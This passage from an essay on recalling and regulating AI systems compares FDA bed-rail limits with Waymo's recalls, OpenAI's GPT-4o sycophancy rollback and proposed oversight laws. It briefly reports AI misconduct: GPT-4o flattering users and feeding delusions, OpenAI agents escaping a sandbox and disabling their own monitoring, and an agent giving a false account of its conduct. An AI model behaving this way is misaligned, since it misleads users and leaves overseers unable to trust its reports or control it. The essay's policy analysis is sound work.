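By the time Waymo filed the recall, every affected car had been running the corrected software for at least 23 days. Waymo owned all the cars, so it had no customers to notify. The filing was still useful because it made the cause public and gave investigators a date after which the violations should have stopped. The FDA gave up that kind of record for hospital beds when it told manufacturers it would not pursue unreported corrections.

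The violations continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

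The August fault may not have recurred that morning. The car had stopped, and a person then gave it the wrong answer, so a correction to the software's priorities could have worked as designed without preventing the violation. But a child crossing the road is in the same danger either way. A recall can remove one cause of accidents and leave another, just as narrowing the space between the bars of a bed rail does nothing about the gap beside the mattress.

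NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations under examination occurred after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo has replied that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the correction was inadequate.

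### A fault that came back on the freeway

Waymo's trouble with roadworks is a clearer case of a failed correction. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

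Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and Waymo had updated all of its driverless cars by 29 June.

Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard" and repeated incursions despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too.

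The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers takes to be the whole fleet. As an interim remedy, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on the software. Earlier in the year, after problems on flooded roads, it similarly tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA.

A restriction like this is crude, but it works even if no one understands the cause, because a car kept off freeways cannot drive into freeway roadworks. The risk comes when the company lifts the restriction, because it then relies on the new software and the tests used to approve it, and in June those tests evidently missed something.

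### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it had supported delusions and destructive ideas.

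OpenAI monitored user feedback and its own data over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acted without waiting for anyone to prove an injury, and the episode lasted about five days.

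OpenAI could act so quickly partly because the fault was obvious. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them could see that the model's praise was excessive. If the model had instead encouraged a delusion in one of every 100,000 conversations, the people affected might not have recognised it, and nobody else would have seen enough conversations to complain.

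The checks before release had failed in different ways. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but that result should have carried little weight because people often enjoy flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

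OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Together, they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The case resembles a sound bed rail and a sound mattress leaving a dangerous gap between them, except that OpenAI had also evaluated the combined model. That evaluation didn't measure sycophancy.

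GPT-4o still showed some sycophancy after OpenAI restored the old version, and the rollback could not undo advice that users had already followed. People at OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy as a risk for some time. The company promised to add tests for it and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

GPT-4o remained in use long afterwards. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days because many users protested. The company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Bed manufacturers rarely had to deal with customers who were strongly attached to the product. The people most at risk from a companion chatbot could be the ones who most want to keep it.

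### What could play the part of the 120 mm limit

A nurse with the FDA's measuring cone could check whether a bed met the 120 mm limit on gaps, which was based on the size of a human head. The most obvious counterpart for a chatbot is a maximum failure rate on a fixed test. A regulator could write a set of conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion, have clinicians define what counts as a dangerous reply, and require that the model give such replies in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts.

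Testing this takes many attempts. If a model gives no dangerous replies in *n* independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean attempts, the rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, and showing that it was below the limit of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000. This is practical for a chatbot because a computer can run the conversations overnight.

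Setting the limit is harder. The expected number of injuries is *N* × *p* × *h*, where *N* is the number of risky conversations, *p* is the chance of a dangerous reply and *h* is the chance that such a reply leads to an injury. Suppose a chatbot has a million risky conversations a week, gives a dangerous reply in one of every 10,000, and 1% of those replies lead to an injury. That comes to one injury a week. If the product became ten times as popular, the same model would still pass the same test, but there would be ten injuries a week. The FDA did not have to adjust its limit for the number of beds, because a gap too narrow for a head is too narrow in every bed. The limit for chatbots is also hard to set because nobody knows *h* with any precision.

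A regulator could instead require a system to do at least as well as a person. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the 2025 recall. Like the head measurements, this rate comes from outside the product. But it may be a poor standard if people behave badly, as five drivers did in Austin that January morning.

A model could also be judged against its previous version, as OpenAI in effect did in April 2025. Under that standard, as under premarket notification for beds, a new product can keep all of its predecessor's faults.

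Unlike the cone test for beds, a fixed set of test conversations would also become less useful over time, because a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or because they have leaked into its training data. The regulator could keep the conversations secret and replace them regularly. This would make results from different years less comparable, which seems acceptable.

Even a system that genuinely passes a test may later fail it, because fixing one behaviour can change others. The same parameters produce everything a chatbot writes, so training it to agree less often with delusions may also affect how it responds to someone who rightly suspects that a partner is dangerous. Waymo's school bus fault came from a change to how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and OpenAI's update was meant to make better use of feedback and memory.

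Developers therefore need to repeat all their tests after a fix, including the ones the old version passed. This creates some false alarms. If a developer runs 200 tests and each has a 5% chance of showing a decline when nothing has changed, about ten will do so by luck. The developer would have to repeat those ten before deciding whether the fix had done damage.

For some systems, a limit on what the system can reach is a better counterpart to the 120 mm limit. An AI agent without permission to delete a company's files cannot delete them by mistake, whatever its failure rate on a test. An inspector could check the permission directly, much as a nurse measures a gap. Waymo's freeway restriction is another such limit.

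Under these limits, passengers lose their freeway trips and a company may have to approve deletions by hand. The limits are also only as reliable as the barriers that enforce them, and OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July 2026. For the companion chatbot, there may be no separate action to block, because the harm comes from the conversation itself. A failure rate, despite its problems, is probably the best available measure there.

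### Old versions and downloaded copies

A developer that can correct a hosted model for everyone at once can spread a fault just as quickly. OpenAI's flawed update reached ChatGPT's users in two days, whereas a manufacturer that made a bad rail in 2005 could add it only slowly to a stock of beds that lasted 15 to 20 years. Sending an update to a small share of users first and watching for complaints limits the damage. Waymo took 12 days to install its school bus correction across its fleet.

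Products built on an old model are more like legacy beds. Developers often let deployers stay on a specific version so that an update doesn't unexpectedly change how their product behaves. Correcting the newest version then doesn't help a clinic whose assistant still runs on last year's. The clinic's supplier may be slow to upgrade, because it wrote its instructions for the old model and would have to test everything again. Unlike a bed manufacturer, though, the developer can end the delay by switching the old version off. It should give notice if it can, since a sudden shutdown could leave patients without answers.

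The developer of an open-weight model cannot correct or withdraw every copy. It can publish a corrected version, warn the deployers it knows about, and ask websites such as Hugging Face to remove the old one, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working. Some will be modified versions under other names, whose users may not realise that the warning applies to them.

Downloaded copies do have safety advantages. A deployer with its own copy would have received a change like OpenAI's in April 2025 only if it had chosen to install it. It could also correct a fault without waiting for the developer. This helps most when the deployer has competent engineers, just as the FDA's voluntary guidance worked better in hospitals than in private homes.

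A recall of an open-weight model would therefore have to go through its deployers. An authority could order a company to stop offering a companion chatbot based on a dangerous model, even if the model's developer was abroad or had closed down, but it could do little about someone running the same model on a laptop. The FDA similarly cannot order companies to take devices back from individuals.

### Who can order a system withdrawn

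The European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to act against general-purpose models themselves. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that ignores the request. Recalling an open-weight model may achieve little once people have downloaded it, although the Commission could still stop the provider from offering it.

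In the United States, regulators' power to have an AI system corrected or withdrawn depends on what the system is used for. NHTSA can order a manufacturer to recall a vehicle with a safety defect, and the FDA can order the recall of a dangerous medical device, including one that uses AI. Bommasani and colleagues think existing regulators could act on many AI risks. Their view holds up well for cars, since Waymo's recalls required no new AI law.

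California's ban on Waymo driving on freeways came much faster than an ordinary federal investigation. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it took effect two days after three cars entered a construction zone, because Waymo needs a state permit to operate and the state could add a restriction to it. The order applied only in California, and Waymo chose to stop driving on freeways elsewhere.

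A chatbot does not need such a permit. SB 53 lets California fine a frontier developer but not withdraw its model. The state's November recommendations would add an emergency shutdown power.

The proposals for federal law differ mainly in when the government could step in. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the government should also be able to block risky training, before there is a model to recall.

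Requiring the government to go to court would protect developers from a regulator that acts on weak evidence or for political reasons. Shutting down a model that millions of people depend on could also do harm. But the threshold in the leaked bill is far higher than the one California applied to Waymo, whose cars had not hurt anyone in the incidents behind the ban. A chatbot that contributed to deaths one at a time would probably never meet the bill's threshold. For that kind of harm, a power to restrict one feature or require a return to an earlier version would be more useful than a power to block the whole model, and easier for a court to accept.

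## Harms for which reports come too late

Recalls, rollbacks and restrictions all begin after someone has noticed a harm or a near miss. The FDA's work on bed rails did too, and the agency took ten years from the first reports to issue its alert and 21 years to issue its limits. Relying on reports assumes that society can bear the first harms while it learns from them. That assumption held reasonably well for beds, because each entrapment killed at most one person and the beds changed little in the meantime. An AI system might harm many people at once, or its developer might replace it before anyone understands what went wrong.

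### How long it takes to collect enough reports

If harmful events occur *r* times a year and people report a share *s* of them, the expected time until a regulator has *k* reports is *k* / (*r* × *s*) years.

Suppose a fault in an AI model causes 20 harmful events a year and people report one in ten. The regulator receives an average of two reports a year, so it can expect to wait five years for ten reports. If the developer replaces the model after six months, the regulator can expect only one. Assuming the events are independent, there is a 37% chance that it gets none and a 26% chance that it gets two or more. A single report cannot show a pattern, though it may be enough to fix a fault if it is as detailed as the invented one from the clinic.

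The table varies the same example.

| Events a year | Share reported | Reports expected in six months | Expected wait for ten reports | Expected harmful events by the tenth report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1 | 5 years | 100 |
| 200 | 10% | 10 | 6 months | 100 |
| 20 | 50% | 5 | 1 year | 20 |
| 20 | 100% | 10 | 6 months | 10 |

A fault in a more popular product harms people faster, so reports arrive sooner, but 100 people have still been harmed by the time of the tenth report. That number is *k* / *s*, the number of reports divided by the share of harms reported, so it does not depend on how fast the harms occur. If people report a larger share, the tenth report arrives sooner and fewer people are harmed before it.

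The formula leaves out the time a regulator takes to act, which was the bigger problem with beds. The FDA received 102 entrapment reports between January 1990 and August 1995, or about 18 a year, so it could have collected 30 in about 20 months. The workgroup's review used reports up to March 2000, but the FDA did not publish its draft guidance until August 2004. Noticing the problem and deciding what to do about it therefore took most of the 21 years.

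This makes the 21 years a poor forecast for AI. OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update within about five days of releasing it. But a fast correction helps only once someone recognises the fault, and in the example each further year of delay adds 20 harmful events.

### When one event is too many

A catastrophe that killed thousands of people would almost certainly be reported, so the regulator would receive its first report after the first such event. By then, the harm that the reporting system was supposed to prevent would have happened.

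A bed-rail death is irreversible too, but the FDA could still make later beds safer. After some AI harms, it might be impossible to prevent further harm. If criminals used an AI model to break a widely used form of encryption, a better standard would protect new messages but could not make the stolen ones secret again. A developer that lost control of a model might be unable to correct it at all. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned in November 2026 that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one with the goals its developers intended, if it were far beyond human understanding (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

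The best reply is that a regulator can learn from near misses before a catastrophe happens. Of the 691 entrapment reports the FDA had received by 2006, 158 (23%) described near misses. AI developers can also report a danger before anyone has exploited it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power but worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

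Near misses give more warning when they are more common and more of them are reported. Suppose there are *m* near misses for every catastrophe, and people report a share *q* of them. If both kinds of event occur independently at steady rates, a regulator can expect *m* × *q* near-miss reports before the first catastrophe. The chance that it gets none is 1 / (1 + *m* × *q*). With 100 near misses per catastrophe and one in ten reported, it can expect ten reports, and the chance of getting none is about 9%.

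The bed rail figures are much worse. The FDA had 158 reports of near misses and 413 of deaths, or 0.38 near-miss reports per reported death. At that ratio, the chance that a death comes before any near-miss report is 72%, and counting unreported deaths would raise it. The ratio is probably low more because facilities did not have to report near misses than because near misses were rare. People will report some near misses voluntarily, but these figures give no reason to expect enough reports before a disaster.

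Industries with a longer history of dangerous accidents formally collect reports of near misses as part of their monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI in July 2026. Even with a good system, a regulator could not wait for a pattern of near misses, because in the example with ten expected warnings, there is a 61% chance that the catastrophe comes before the tenth. The regulator would have to open a full investigation after a single serious near miss, such as the Hugging Face intrusion.

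The assumption of steady rates is also optimistic. A new model may be able to do something no earlier model could, so its first serious failure could be the catastrophe itself. Failures of weaker models are a useful warning only if someone works out what a stronger model would do in the same situation.

### When the product changes first

A hospital bed lasts 15 to 20 years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A reporting system as slow as the FDA's would produce advice about models that nobody had used for years.

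The categories in an incident register can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification based on the technology in use before the transformer (the design behind today's language models) would now put most incidents under "other". If the categories kept changing, one year's reports could no longer be compared with another's. The FDA's zones avoided this problem because they described places where a body could get stuck. Categories based on the harm and the circumstances should last longer than those based on how the model works.

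Faults can also outlast the version in which they first appear. GPT-4o remained somewhat sycophantic after OpenAI restored the earlier version, and Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after a software update. In the illustrative case, a fault that lasted through four successive six-month versions would be expected to produce four reports instead of one. That is still few, and a regulator could connect them only if each report described the behaviour well enough for someone to recognise it as the same.

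Searching the logs helps more, because one good report could lead the developer to the other nine or so cases from the same six months. But the developer needs a first report to start the search, and in the example there is a 37% chance that none ever arrives. The search also works only if the harm leaves a recognisable trace in the conversation.

Another option is for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, as *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues they should, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. If the developer in the example kept its model for a year instead of six months, the expected number of reports would rise from one to two. That is a small gain, so the case for slowing down depends mainly on what developers and outside testers do with the extra time.

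### When an AI system misreports its own conduct

Unlike a bed rail, an AI system can give a false account of its conduct to the person investigating it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had given a user such an account (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One case does not show how common this is. A false account may be an error rather than deception, but either would mislead an investigator who relied on it.

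False accounts could distort a register more than ordinary under-reporting does. The entrapments that the FDA missed seem to have been much like the ones reported to it, but unreported AI incidents may differ from reported ones. Suppose a company's agents make 100 ordinary errors in a year and break a restriction ten times, and that the violations matter more. If the register received reports of 90 errors but only one violation, because the agents' own accounts hid the other nine, violations would make up about 1% of its reports when their true share was 9%.

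Reports from victims and outsiders are the natural remedy. Hugging Face and the school district in Austin both had evidence that did not depend on the company responsible or its AI system. Investigators can also compare an agent's account with records the agent has no permission to change.

Reporting works best when the harm reaches someone who can notice it. Sidhu and colleagues write that developers and deployers may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, which would then be found only through reports from the people affected. If an AI agent misbehaves only on its developer's own computers, there may be no victim or outsider to report it, which is one argument for letting independent people work inside AI companies.

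### The argument over checks before release

Amodei wants such people inside the companies, among other measures. In June 2026 he argued that AI needs rigorous testing, as cars, aeroplanes and drugs do, and that a release should be blocked or reversed if the model is not safe enough (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from the same month, would have developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

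The November proposal goes further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes stopping AI development but sets out five elements for a law on frontier models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
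- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, among others. The government could block a release, internal use or training.
- Independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

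Axios reports a suggested wait of 60 to 90 days. At the illustrative rate of two reports a year, an average of about half a report would arrive in 90 days, so the wait would be useful mainly for testing.

Altman and Brockman made a similar proposal the same day. Companies would have shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to prove their safeguards before exceeding each one. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that OpenAI did not say who would enforce this.

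Poor enforcement can easily weaken a mandatory check. One proposed framework would require CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would then only delay a dangerous model.

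Supporters of these checks can cite the bed rail record as evidence of the harm done by waiting. Head sizes were known long before 2006, and a simple test of the space between the bars could have kept some dangerous rails off the market. But the record also shows that review before sale can fail, because premarket review of powered beds missed gaps that opened only in use.

Gailmard and colleagues argue that many AI risks may likewise become apparent only after release, which limits what testing beforehand can do. OpenAI tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before releasing it, but did not test for sycophancy. Testing in advance makes more sense for the dangers on Amodei's list, because evaluators already know what to look for and a single failure could do great harm.

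### Capture, liability and acting on shown harm

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules that suit them and that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. He argued that large laboratories could pay the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

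He is right about fixed costs. A $5 million evaluation is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue and ruinous for one with $10 million. But Amodei's proposal is for frontier models, so a law could set a threshold that exempts most small models. The exemption would have a drawback, because safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones people can download and modify.

Some people who want regulation distrust the companies' role in it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks regulation is necessary but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. They object to who writes the rules, and Congress could address that by writing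 strict rules itself.

The bed rail case gives some support to worries about industry influence, but not to Sacks's fear of rules so demanding that they keep competitors out. Bed manufacturers sat on the workgroup that wrote the limits, and they resisted warning labels. Their influence seems to have made the rules weaker. The case also shows that an industry can shape the response to a harm even when that response comes only after evidence.

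Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said fear of AI was becoming "a panic". A draft US bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), argues more carefully that negligence law suits a fast-changing technology better than fixed rules or licences. A court can consider whether a developer took reasonable care with its current model, even though the statutes may have been written for older ones.

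In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei accepts liability but wants regulation as well. Mowshowitz agrees, because he thinks liability alone gives companies the wrong incentives. One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to lose only $50 million, so liability gives it reason to spend only a twentieth of what the danger justifies spending on prevention.

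Families could sue over bed rail deaths, but rails with wide openings still stayed in use for years, and fear of lawsuits may have discouraged reporting.

The early international standard for powered beds is better evidence for waiting until harm has been shown, because it measured the gaps without a mattress and so missed the main hazard. Rules written too early can fail in the same way and then be hard to change. Ziosi et al. call this half of an "evidence dilemma" in the Carnegie guide. The other half is that delay can leave society exposed to serious risks.

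Even so, the standard's limit on openings within the rail was sound. An incomplete rule would have prevented some deaths while the reports revealed the rest of the problem. People still died in beds while regulators waited for better evidence, but they died one at a time. If a single AI accident killed 1,000 people, it would cause almost twice as many deaths as the 531 the FDA had counted in beds by 2013, and they would all occur before a regulator received its first report of harm.
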